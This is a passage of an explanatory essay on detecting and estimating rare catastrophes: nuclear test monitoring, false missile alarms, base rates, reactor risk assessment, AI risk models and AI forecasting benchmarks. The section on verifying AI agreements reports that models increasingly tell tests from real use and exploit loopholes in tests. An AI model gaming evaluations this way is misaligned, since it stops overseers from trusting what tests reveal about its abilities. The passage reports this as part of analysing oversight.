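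A country could tamper with a station on its own territory. The CTBTO therefore fits the equipment with devices that reveal tampering, and each station digitally signs its data so that analysts in Vienna can tell whether anyone has altered them. The Vienna centre processes the data and sends them to member states, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017). For a country without satellites, this is much better than relying on national technical means, because it no longer has to depend on a superpower's account of what happened.

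The network detected all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. It is clearly sensitive, since it also picks up earthquakes and conventional explosions, including the one that devastated Beirut in 2020. But six tests is a small sample, and a network that detected only 60% of such tests would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all six. A state that wanted to keep a test secret would also probably make it smaller and choose the site more carefully, so North Korea's declared tests provide little evidence of how often the network would detect a secret one.

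### False alarms of missile attack

Around 1980, American warning satellites and radars sent data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, whose computers were inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its assessment to the Pentagon, a reserve command centre and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers. When a command post saw signs of a launch, its officers held a conference call. The routine kind was called a *missile display conference*. A *threat assessment conference* brought in senior commanders, and a *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president.

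Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a research site that reconstructed the false alarms of 1980 from declassified documents, reports that 1,500 to 2,000 events a year led to a display conference. Officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be possible threats to North America. No one had ever called a missile attack conference.

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Forden recounts in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that officers then looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations. Neither showed any missiles, and the officers cancelled the alert, six minutes after the alarm according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

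The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software that simulated an attack for testing the computers and had somehow got into the live display. It calls the usual explanation, that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander wrote to the head of the Air Force that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault, and that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both (Hartinger, 1980). The Air Force still took the sensible precaution of spending $16 million on a separate site for testing software, so that nobody would need to run a simulated attack on the live system.

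The next false alarms came from a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 the chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. At 2:28 NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon turned the engines off. But false numbers then appeared at the Pentagon, where an officer called a display conference at 2:39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference ten minutes later. By then, according to a Senate report, staff at every command post were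 convinced that the data were wrong. A command plane took off in the Pacific anyway. The conference ended at 2:57. Three days later, the chip that had caused the false alarm produced another, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

The sensors stopped this alarm too, since they showed no missiles. It also helped that the numbers kept changing and differed from one command post to another. It is harder to explain why this took half an hour. The Senate report said that the officer called the higher conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* considers this explanation far too generous and suggests that the officers were following checklists, which had no entry for a machine that was obviously malfunctioning.

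*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists the repairs NORAD made to deal with the particular fault: a program to check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, a screen showing staff what they were sending, and line tests that no longer looked like attack warnings. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that an unrelated malfunction might still cause another false alarm, and that people would have to catch it.

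(One famous story may belong to either year. A military assistant woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The November alarm happened shortly before nine in the morning, according to Forden, so June seems more likely.)

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the satellite itself. Soviet warning satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and sunlight reflected from clouds would seldom cause false alarms. That night the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of light, and the system reported five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the monitoring centre, judged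 the alarm false because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing.

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) disputes the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, because at least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm after him. Even if they had all believed it, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, and the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles until the system detected nuclear explosions on its territory. Forden, however, thinks the Soviet Union might have launched if the reflections had looked like hundreds of missiles. The answer depends on whether Soviet leaders would have followed their procedure under that pressure, which is unknown. The procedure was good protection against false alarms. The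 analyst Bruce Blair argues that the United States weakened a similar safeguard in the late 1970s, when it adopted plans that allowed it to launch before an attack was confirmed.

Forden concludes that warning satellites have been most valuable for reassuring leaders that no attack was under way. His fourth case is from 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American missile, and President Yeltsin activated the device that connected him with his military advisers. Russia's own satellites would have shown that no missiles had left the American fields. The United States later offered to share its warning data through a joint centre, but Forden thinks this could not have provided the same reassurance, because Russia would never expect the United States to report its own attack.

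### Why most alarms of a rare event are false

All these alarms were false, as one would expect even from very good equipment. The reason is the *base rate*, which is how often a given kind of event happens, regardless of the evidence in any particular case.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Attacks come once in 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Over that period the system will give about 100 false alarms and, very probably, one true one. When the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is 0.99 / (0.99 + 100), or about 1%.

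Detecting more attacks would hardly make the alarms more reliable. Even if the system caught every attack, only 1% of alarms would be real, because nearly all alarms come on days without an attack. Cutting false alarms to one day in 10,000 would raise that share to about 9%.

A second system helps much more, provided that it fails for different reasons. If two independent systems each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. When both sound, the probability of an attack is about 91%. But requiring both to sound raises the share of attacks missed from 1% to about 2%. This is why checking the satellites and the radars was so useful in 1979 and 1980. The screens at the other command posts added almost nothing, because they all got their false numbers from NORAD.

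The base rate also changes. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of an attack on any given day rises to one in 100. A single alarm from the original system is then right about 91% of the time. Officers are therefore right to take an alarm more seriously during a crisis, but a false alarm is also far more dangerous then, because they are more likely to believe it. The base rate for an attack that has never happened can't be calculated from past cases, so someone has to forecast it.

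An alarm that is right 1% of the time is still useful. Before it sounded, the chance of an attack that day was one in 100,000, so an attack is now about 1,000 times as likely. That justifies a quick check and perhaps some easily reversed precautions, but not a retaliatory strike. Starting the bombers' engines in 1980 was arguably such a precaution, because the crews could turn them off again, but it still carried some risk. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own, a defence official said only that he hoped they had good safeguards.

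### Looking for new diseases in sewage

Health authorities also have to find rare events among many harmless ones, but they usually have days rather than minutes. The AI applications that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed up include monitoring systems that would detect a dangerous virus early enough to contain it. These systems could use data from sewage. Infected people shed genetic material from many viruses into it, whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor, so one sample can cover a whole city.

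A laboratory can run a targeted test on a sample to look for a virus it already knows. This is cheap and sensitive, but it will miss a virus that nobody thought to look for. The laboratory can instead sequence everything in the sample, reading millions or billions of genetic fragments and comparing them with known organisms. This can reveal something new, but nearly all the fragments come from bacteria and other harmless sources, and the laboratory pays to read those too.

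How early this method detects a virus depends largely on how many fragments a laboratory reads. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when 1% of a city has caught a new virus, one fragment in 100 million comes from it. If analysts need ten such fragments to be sure, they have to read a billion. To find the virus when only 0.1% of the city has caught it, they have to read ten billion, at roughly ten times the cost. If infections double every four days, the extra reading detects the virus about 13 days earlier. That could be worth the money if officials can still contain the disease by acting sooner, but not if the sample waits two weeks for a courier.

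Officials also have to be able to act on a warning. In 2022 British health authorities found poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors had reported any paralysed patients, and offered the city's children an extra dose of vaccine. They knew the virus, they had a vaccine, and polio in London was unusual enough to justify acting. With an unfamiliar sequence, officials would have none of these advantages. Most unfamiliar sequences in sewage are presumably harmless, so most alarms would be false, for the same statistical reason as with missile warnings. Officials would need a second source of evidence, such as patients with the same virus in nearby hospitals.

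### Verifying agreements on AI

Governments or companies might agree to limit how fast they develop AI, or what kinds of system they build. Each would want to know that the others were complying. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could improve monitoring, or act as an arms inspector that examines a rival's secrets and reports only whether the rival has kept the agreement. They also suggest that sufficiently robust systems might enforce parts of a treaty, and that AI could watch for people building weapons without exposing everybody's private information to human officials.

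An AI inspector could be useful because companies and states have good reasons to keep human inspectors away from their most valuable models, as the superpowers kept inspectors away from their missiles. But both sides would have to trust the inspector. A state that suspects its rival of cheating will also suspect an inspector that its rival built, as Russia would have suspected American warning data. The two sides could build the inspector together or each examine its code, though proving that a complex AI system has no hidden behaviour is difficult. These are all proposals, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt report no trials of them.

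Signatures and tamper detectors already protect the data from the test-ban stations, and similar tools could protect a meter in a data centre. Experience with SALT suggests that an agreement should limit things inspectors can count, such as data centres or the specialised chips inside them, rather than what an AI system can do. Large data centres are visible from above and use a lot of electricity. But counting them would not reveal what their chips were doing, and the number of chips becomes a poorer guide to capability as developers learn to do more with each one.

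Verifying limits on capability would require testing the models. Developers already run such tests, so there is more practical experience with this part of verification than with any other, but that experience is not encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Tests could therefore miss a dangerous ability even if the developer was honest. A developer who wanted to cheat could make detection harder still, for example by showing inspectors a weaker model.

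Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion, or could lock in a decision people later regret. Automatic enforcement would be particularly dangerous if the detector gave false alarms. If cheating is rare, many accusations will be wrong, and a system that punished every apparent violation at once would leave no time to check them. Monitoring is a better place to start. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by having one team hide a forbidden training run in a working data centre while another tries to find it, and counting how often the second team accuses an innocent user.

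## Models that estimate the risk of accidents

In the early 1970s, engineers could not estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown by counting past cases, because no commercial reactor of the water-cooled type used in the United States had melted down. But they did have records of pumps, valves and generators, which fail fairly often. *Probabilistic risk assessment* combines the chances of such small failures to estimate the chance of a large accident.

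### From small failures to a large one

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reduces probabilistic risk assessment to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

An analyst first names the event to avoid, usually damage to the reactor's core. The analyst then works backwards through its possible causes, and the causes of those causes, down to a broken part or an operator's mistake. The resulting diagram is a *fault tree*, whose branches meet at two kinds of gate. At an "and" gate, everything below has to go wrong, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities, provided the failures are independent. At an "or" gate, any one failure is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are all small. Operating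 records supply the figures for common parts, and experts estimate many of the others. The tree gives the total probability of the event, and the branches with the highest probabilities show where most of the risk comes from.

Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which is enough on its own. Each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in every 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01). But both draw water through the same valve, and once in every 1,000 times, a maintenance worker has left it shut. The reactor therefore loses both pumps about 11 times in 10,000 (0.001 + 0.0001). The shut valve is a *common-cause failure*, a single event that disables several safeguards assumed to be independent.

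Ten of those eleven failures happen because workers forget the valve. A third pump would be expensive and would only reduce the total to ten. A checklist that made workers forget the valve half as often would reduce it to six.

To turn this into a yearly risk, the analyst draws an *event tree*, which starts with an event such as a leaking pipe and follows what happens next as each safety system works or fails. If leaks that require the pumps happen once in 100 years, a leak without cooling happens about once in 90,000 years.

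Estimates of accident risk can be far too low if they treat failures as independent when a single event could cause several of them. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives the example of the Fukushima plant in Japan, where a tsunami in 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in that year would be about one in 100 billion.

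### The Reactor Safety Study

According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, American regulators originally relied on cautious design and several layers of protection, and they required plants to withstand a set of serious accidents. They did not yet calculate the odds of a meltdown.

In March 1972 an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Rasmussen proposed combining fault trees with more powerful computers and the growing record of how reactor parts performed (Nuclear News, 2021). He and Saul Levine of the commission led a three-year, $3 million project. Some officials hoped it would prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to a history by the NRC.

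The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated that a fleet of 100 reactors would have about one severe accident in 200 years, or one in 20,000 years for each reactor. Its findings about the causes were more useful. Engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that smaller leaks could contribute more to the risk. They also drew attention to human error, common-cause failures and the steam generators' auxiliary feed pumps, which were not classed as safety equipment.

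Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but the margins of error "greatly understated". Data were scarce, some of the statistics were wrong, and nobody knew how to quantify common-cause failures. A reactor has perhaps billions of possible chains of events, so analysts have to leave most out and can never be certain that they kept the important ones.

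The group could not tell whether the total was too high or too low, because the study had errors in both directions. Its weak treatment of common causes probably made reactors look safer than they were. But it also made them look more dangerous because it left out operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had more likely overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by a factor of less than four. Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience had already shown them to be.

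The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had presented the low probabilities with far too much confidence. It also admitted that the peer review had been inadequate.

Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to take the rest of the study into account. It had found that a problem with check valves, which let water flow only one way, contributed most to the risk in one type of reactor, and the plants concerned had already dealt with it. But the study had also identified small leaks, human errors and disruptions to normal operation as important sources of risk, and the NRC's research and regulation hardly reflected this.

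In March 1979, six months after the review, all three occurred together at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The main pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the auxiliary pumps for the first eight minutes. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, so cooling water leaked out of the reactor. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

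The accident supported the study's list of weak points but cast doubt on its estimate of the overall chance of a meltdown. The study's figure of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years implied about a 2.5% chance of one in the roughly 500 reactor-years that American plants had run by then. The accident fits Lewis's wide margins of error better than the study's narrow ones, though a single accident can't refute an estimate. It also exposed a weakness of fault trees. It is easy to include an operator who forgets to open a valve, but much harder to list all the ways in which a competent operator might misunderstand what is happening and turn down a working safety system.

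Analysts later found other gaps. The 1975 study had looked only briefly at fires, and analysts developed detailed fire models after the fire at Browns Ferry. Most assessments had considered only running reactors until a French study showed that, under some conditions, a reactor that is shut down can be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power.

### Calculated and observed accidents

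By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted, or one for every 1,900 reactor-years. The rates calculated in risk assessments are much lower. Siu and colleagues collected assessments of 61 American reactors, most of them done in 2008 or later, and the average rate is about one in 20,000 reactor-years. For new designs, the calculated rates range from one in 500,000 to one in 25 million.

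The observed rate depends on which accidents one includes. The table gives Raju's two counts and three others that Siu and colleagues describe.

| What counts as an accident | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage in any reactor ever connected to the grid, including experimental ones | 11 | 1,300 |
| Significant melting in a commercial reactor | 8 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 2,500 |
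| Only Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima | 4 | 3,600 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | about 5,000 |

These choices change the answer by a factor of about four. Even the most lenient count gives a rate four times the average for American plants.

Raju thinks Fukushima should count as three accidents, because the total years of operation include those of all three reactors. He is right about the rate per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are weaker evidence than three separate accidents would be. His statistical test assumes that accidents are independent, so he repeats it with Fukushima as a single accident.

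The test uses the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare events. If accidents happen at a rate λ per reactor-year, the probability of exactly *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years is (λT)ⁿe^(−λT)/n!. Indian officials had claimed a rate of one accident per 10 million reactor-years for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in the world's entire record would be 0.0015. Raju starts by treating every rate as equally plausible, then updates on the accidents that happened. Even under assumptions that favour the industry, the probability that the true rate is as low as the officials claimed is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

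That refutes any claim that the world's reactors have been so safe. It doesn't show how safe a new design is, because the accident record comes from older reactors. Raju replies that the conclusion holds even if safety has improved exponentially, but a particular design could still be much safer than the trend suggests.

Siu and colleagues object more broadly that estimating one plant's risk from the world's record means assuming that all reactors are interchangeable and that none has changed over the years. But designs and sites differ, and plants made many changes after Three Mile Island. The American record alone, with one meltdown in about 3,840 reactor-years, is compatible with the calculations. If the true rate were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 17% chance of at least one in that time.

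Some of the calculated differences between plants evidently come from the analysts rather than from real differences in risk, which weakens this defence. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas with its twin, Callaway in Missouri, which has the same standardised design. The calculated probability that some events would damage the core was 10 to 20 times higher at Callaway. The calculated risk at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was at first 13 times that of its sister plant, Sequoyah, but recalculation reduced this to about twice.

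The published margins of error don't show this. They often span a factor of ten or more, but Siu and colleagues say the margins typically cover only uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model. They usually leave out the possibility that the model itself is wrong, and they omit risks outside its scope, such as sabotage. The record is therefore the better guide to the total risk for reactors as a group, though it is almost no help in deciding which valve to repair at Callaway.

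### Applying the method to AI

Researchers have recently tried to model the risks of AI in the same way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure meant to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to cyberattacks by people who use AI.

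The modellers specify an attacker, a target and a method of attack, then divide the attack into steps. They use past incidents to estimate the harm such attacks do without AI. They then estimate how much AI changes the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage a successful attack does. To link these estimates to a particular AI system, they use its scores on tests of computer security skills.

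For example, if attackers make 100 attempts a year and each attempt requires four steps that each work half the time, about six attacks succeed (100 × 0.5⁴). If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 60% and doubles the number of attempts, about 26 succeed. At $1 million per successful attack, the expected damage rises from about $6 million to $26 million a year. The higher success rate and the extra attempts each roughly double the damage, so a defender could look for ways to reduce either.

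No historical record shows how much a given test score improves a criminal's chances, so experts have to estimate it. They use a version of the *Delphi method*, in which they make separate estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise. Each estimate consists of three values, typically a low, a middle and a high one, which the modellers turn into a range. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from all the ranges to find the range for the total.

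Experts are scarce and expensive, so Barrett and colleagues also had large language models act as experts. The researchers call this experimental and warn against using the figures directly for decisions without further validation.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this work. Murray co-wrote the paper, so its criticisms come partly from people who want the method to succeed. The paper finds that most analyses of AI catastrophes describe scenarios without giving probabilities, which makes it hard to use them to decide which precautions should come first or how much risk to accept.

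Quantitative models have other problems. Tests can show that an AI system has a skill, but not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident reports rarely show how much AI contributed. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to find out what they could have done without it. Few experts know both AI and the field under attack. *Superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, might help, but nobody knows whether their skill extends to such technical questions. A language model used to estimate risk may have the same blind spots as the system it is assessing.

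Most of the models also assume that their inputs are independent, which is the same mistake as assuming that backup generators fail independently. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose modellers think a new system is equally likely to give attackers a 40% chance of success at each of the four steps or an 80% chance at each. If they use the average of 60% for each step, they get a 13% chance of a successful attack. The correct figure is the average of 0.4⁴ and 0.8⁴, or about 22%.

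A *Bayesian network* can represent such connections. It is a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors leading to it. But its probability tables grow quickly as causes are added. A factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, and experts would have to fill in most of them by judgement. A standard Bayesian network also can't include loops, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

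The workshop's participants also worried about what the models leave out. A model that covers only a few scenarios probably gives a total that is too low. If its numbers are sound, it can show that the risk is above an acceptable limit, but not that the risk is below the limit, which is what a company needs to know when deciding whether a system is safe to release.

No one can check the totals against experience either. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that worry the modellers have not happened, and the models are supposed to help prevent them. The reactor study had much the same problem before Three Mile Island, although it could draw on records of how pumps and valves had performed.

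### Using the ranking without the total

A model can improve judgement even if its estimate of total risk is unreliable, as long as it correctly shows where the weak points are. Siu and colleagues explain that this is easier than getting the total right, because when an analyst uses the same model to compare a plant before and after a proposed change, many of the model's errors affect both results and largely cancel out. The NRC therefore considers the change in calculated risk as well as the total when a plant's owner asks to alter something.

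A model can rank fixes correctly even if its numbers are quite far off, but not if it omits an important cause. Suppose each pump in the imaginary two-pump reactor fails twice as often as the records suggest. The reactor then loses both pumps 14 times in 10,000 instead of 11, and the valve is still the first thing to fix. But if the analyst never thought of the valve, the model would predict that a third pump makes failures 100 times rarer, and the analyst would recommend adding one. The third pump would actually reduce failures by about 9%.

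The reactor study's record supports using models in this way. Its ranking led plants to deal with the check valves and gave regulators good reason to worry about small leaks and operators' mistakes before Three Mile Island, even though the study probably overstated the certainty of its total. Later assessments led to changes at many plants. Nobody can say how many meltdowns those changes prevented, but plants could make them without knowing whether the overall risk was one in 5,000 or one in 50,000.

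A government deciding whether to allow nuclear power, or an insurer setting a premium, needs to know the total risk, and a ranking gives little help. Comparing totals from separate models is also risky, as the twin plants in Kansas and Missouri show.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models of AI risk could give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same safeguards as most effective at reducing it. That would be enough for a defender with a limited budget to choose safeguards. But the agreement would mean little if both models left out the same scenarios or took their numbers from the same language model, because they could then have the same errors.

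Researchers can test the experts' estimates for some of the individual steps. They can give one group of novice hackers access to an AI system, have a similar group work without it, and compare the difference between the two groups' success rates with the experts' estimate. If the estimate is badly wrong, there is little reason to trust the same experts' ranking of the steps that researchers can't test.

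## Forecasting by crowds, experts and AI systems

Experts who supply numbers for a risk model rarely find out how accurate those numbers were. Forecasting tournaments give people that feedback, because every question has a date by which the answer will be known. They have shown that some people predict political and economic events much better than others, and by late 2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up with these better forecasters. But most tournament questions concern the next few months, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to forecasts of a catastrophe that might happen decades from now.

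### From a worry to a score

A forecast can be scored only if it names an event, a date and a way to settle whether the event happened. A prediction that an outbreak will "get out of hand" can't be scored, because the phrase has no exact meaning and no deadline. In the summer of 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who were not passengers on the ship MV Hondius, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Five such cases would not be a catastrophe, but they would show that the virus had spread beyond the ship's passengers, and forecasters would know the answer by September.

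A precise question never quite matches the worry behind it. If the virus infected four people in four different cities, that would be more alarming than six infections in one isolated household, but only the household cases would count as a "yes". Several questions about the same outbreak therefore cover the worry better than one.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For each question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average over the questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

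The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Forecasters can't change the second term, which comes from luck, but they can make the first term zero by giving the true chance. If that is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, while 60% and 100% both have an expected score of 0.20. Forecasting 20 points too high therefore worsens the expected score as much as forecasting 20 points too low. A forecaster can also check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. About 80% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 80% should happen.

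Scores on different questions are hard to compare. A person who predicts every morning that it won't rain in the Sahara will get an excellent Brier score without any skill. Anyone comparing forecasters should therefore give them the same questions or adjust their scores for difficulty.

The score also barely distinguishes forecasters who disagree about rare events. Suppose one gives a disaster a 1% chance of happening this year and another gives it 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001, both too small to noticeably affect an average over a hundred ordinary questions. Yet a government might spend ten times as much on prevention if it believed the first forecaster.

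### Combining forecasts

A group's combined forecast is usually better than most of its members' forecasts, because their errors partly cancel out. If one person gives an event a 60% chance and another is certain of it, their average forecast is 80%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0, an average of 0.08, while the combined forecast's squared error is 0.04. If it doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.68, while the combined forecast's is 0.64.

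For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of its forecasters' probabilities. If five people say 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 60%, the median is 15%, while the mean is 22%. Using the median limits the influence of a member who has misread the question, but also of one who knows something the others don't. In a *prediction market*, people buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens. A price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 30%. If all the forecasters or traders share an error, neither method corrects it.

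The best-known evidence on individual skill comes from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it, partly by identifying the most accurate forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, and putting them in teams. Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times. In the project's experiments, teams also did better than people working alone. The company Good Judgment now sells superforecasters' predictions.

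### How an AI forecaster works

Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary large language model with scaffolding, a program that takes it through a long research process. The program first searches for news and data about the question. The model then looks for a base rate. For example, if the question is whether a company will file to sell shares before March, it might estimate how often companies in a similar position have filed within such a period. The model then adjusts that figure for the details of the case. The program usually repeats the process several times and combines the answers.

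Metaculus has published the instructions it gives to its own bots. The model receives the question, the rules for settling it, a summary of the news and the date. Before giving a probability, it has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

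Teams have built on this in different ways. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two equally accurate systems from late 2025 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The AI company xAI gave its Grok model the question, search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The company Cassi's system broke the question into smaller ones, searched for each, discarded old or irrelevant results and passed the rest to several models. Another model then used their reasoning to produce the final forecast. If the question came from a prediction platform and the forecast was far from the price there, a model reviewed it. This review improved Cassi's Brier score by almost 0.01.

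AI forecasts are cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while the company FutureSearch offers one for a few dollars in ten minutes. Developers can also give an AI system the same old question many times, with only the information available at the time, and see which changes to its instructions would have improved its forecast. This doesn't work with people who already know the outcome. A language model may also know it if its training data include later events, so a good result on old questions is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a good result on new ones.

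### Have AI systems caught up with the best people?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Early in 2026 superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, and Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that the two would be level by about November.

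In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal, since a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The Institute claimed only that AI systems had probably reached parity already, and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

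Its human forecasts date from July 2024, so the superforecasters and the new AI systems answered different questions. The comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the Institute admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. It also criticizes the questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, because governments don't bring forecasters problems of that kind. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but these are fair criticisms of a claim about superforecasters at their best.

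Good Judgment also asked whether the AI systems were forecasting at all. On market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly with those prices (0.994). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post by a pseudonymous analyst who published the code, examined this question using 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entrants, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was reliably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of entrants tested, since a few would beat the market by luck.

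This test used the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price the entrants saw ten days earlier. Traders had learned more in those ten days, which made the test harder than that description suggests. Systems with search tools could look up the newer price, so the comparison isn't absurd. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than copying it.

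Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to passing. Each beats the market when tested alone, without allowing for the other 525 entrants. On 57 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100. Dominus considers it fair to test them alone because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whose forecasts were the benchmark's point of comparison from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out for doing well on the same leaderboard.

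Seeing the market price helps weaker systems. Dominus reports that the Institute's own models, which lack the tools of the best entrants, scored 51.5 without the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it. A forecaster that depends on market prices is of little use for a danger that no market covers.

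The Institute announced a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, but the results do not seem to have been published by early December. The best live evidence comes from Metaculus, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros and selected for their records, with a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same new questions, and Metaculus hides the Pros' answers from the bots. The table gives the results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score below zero means that the bots did worse.

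| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
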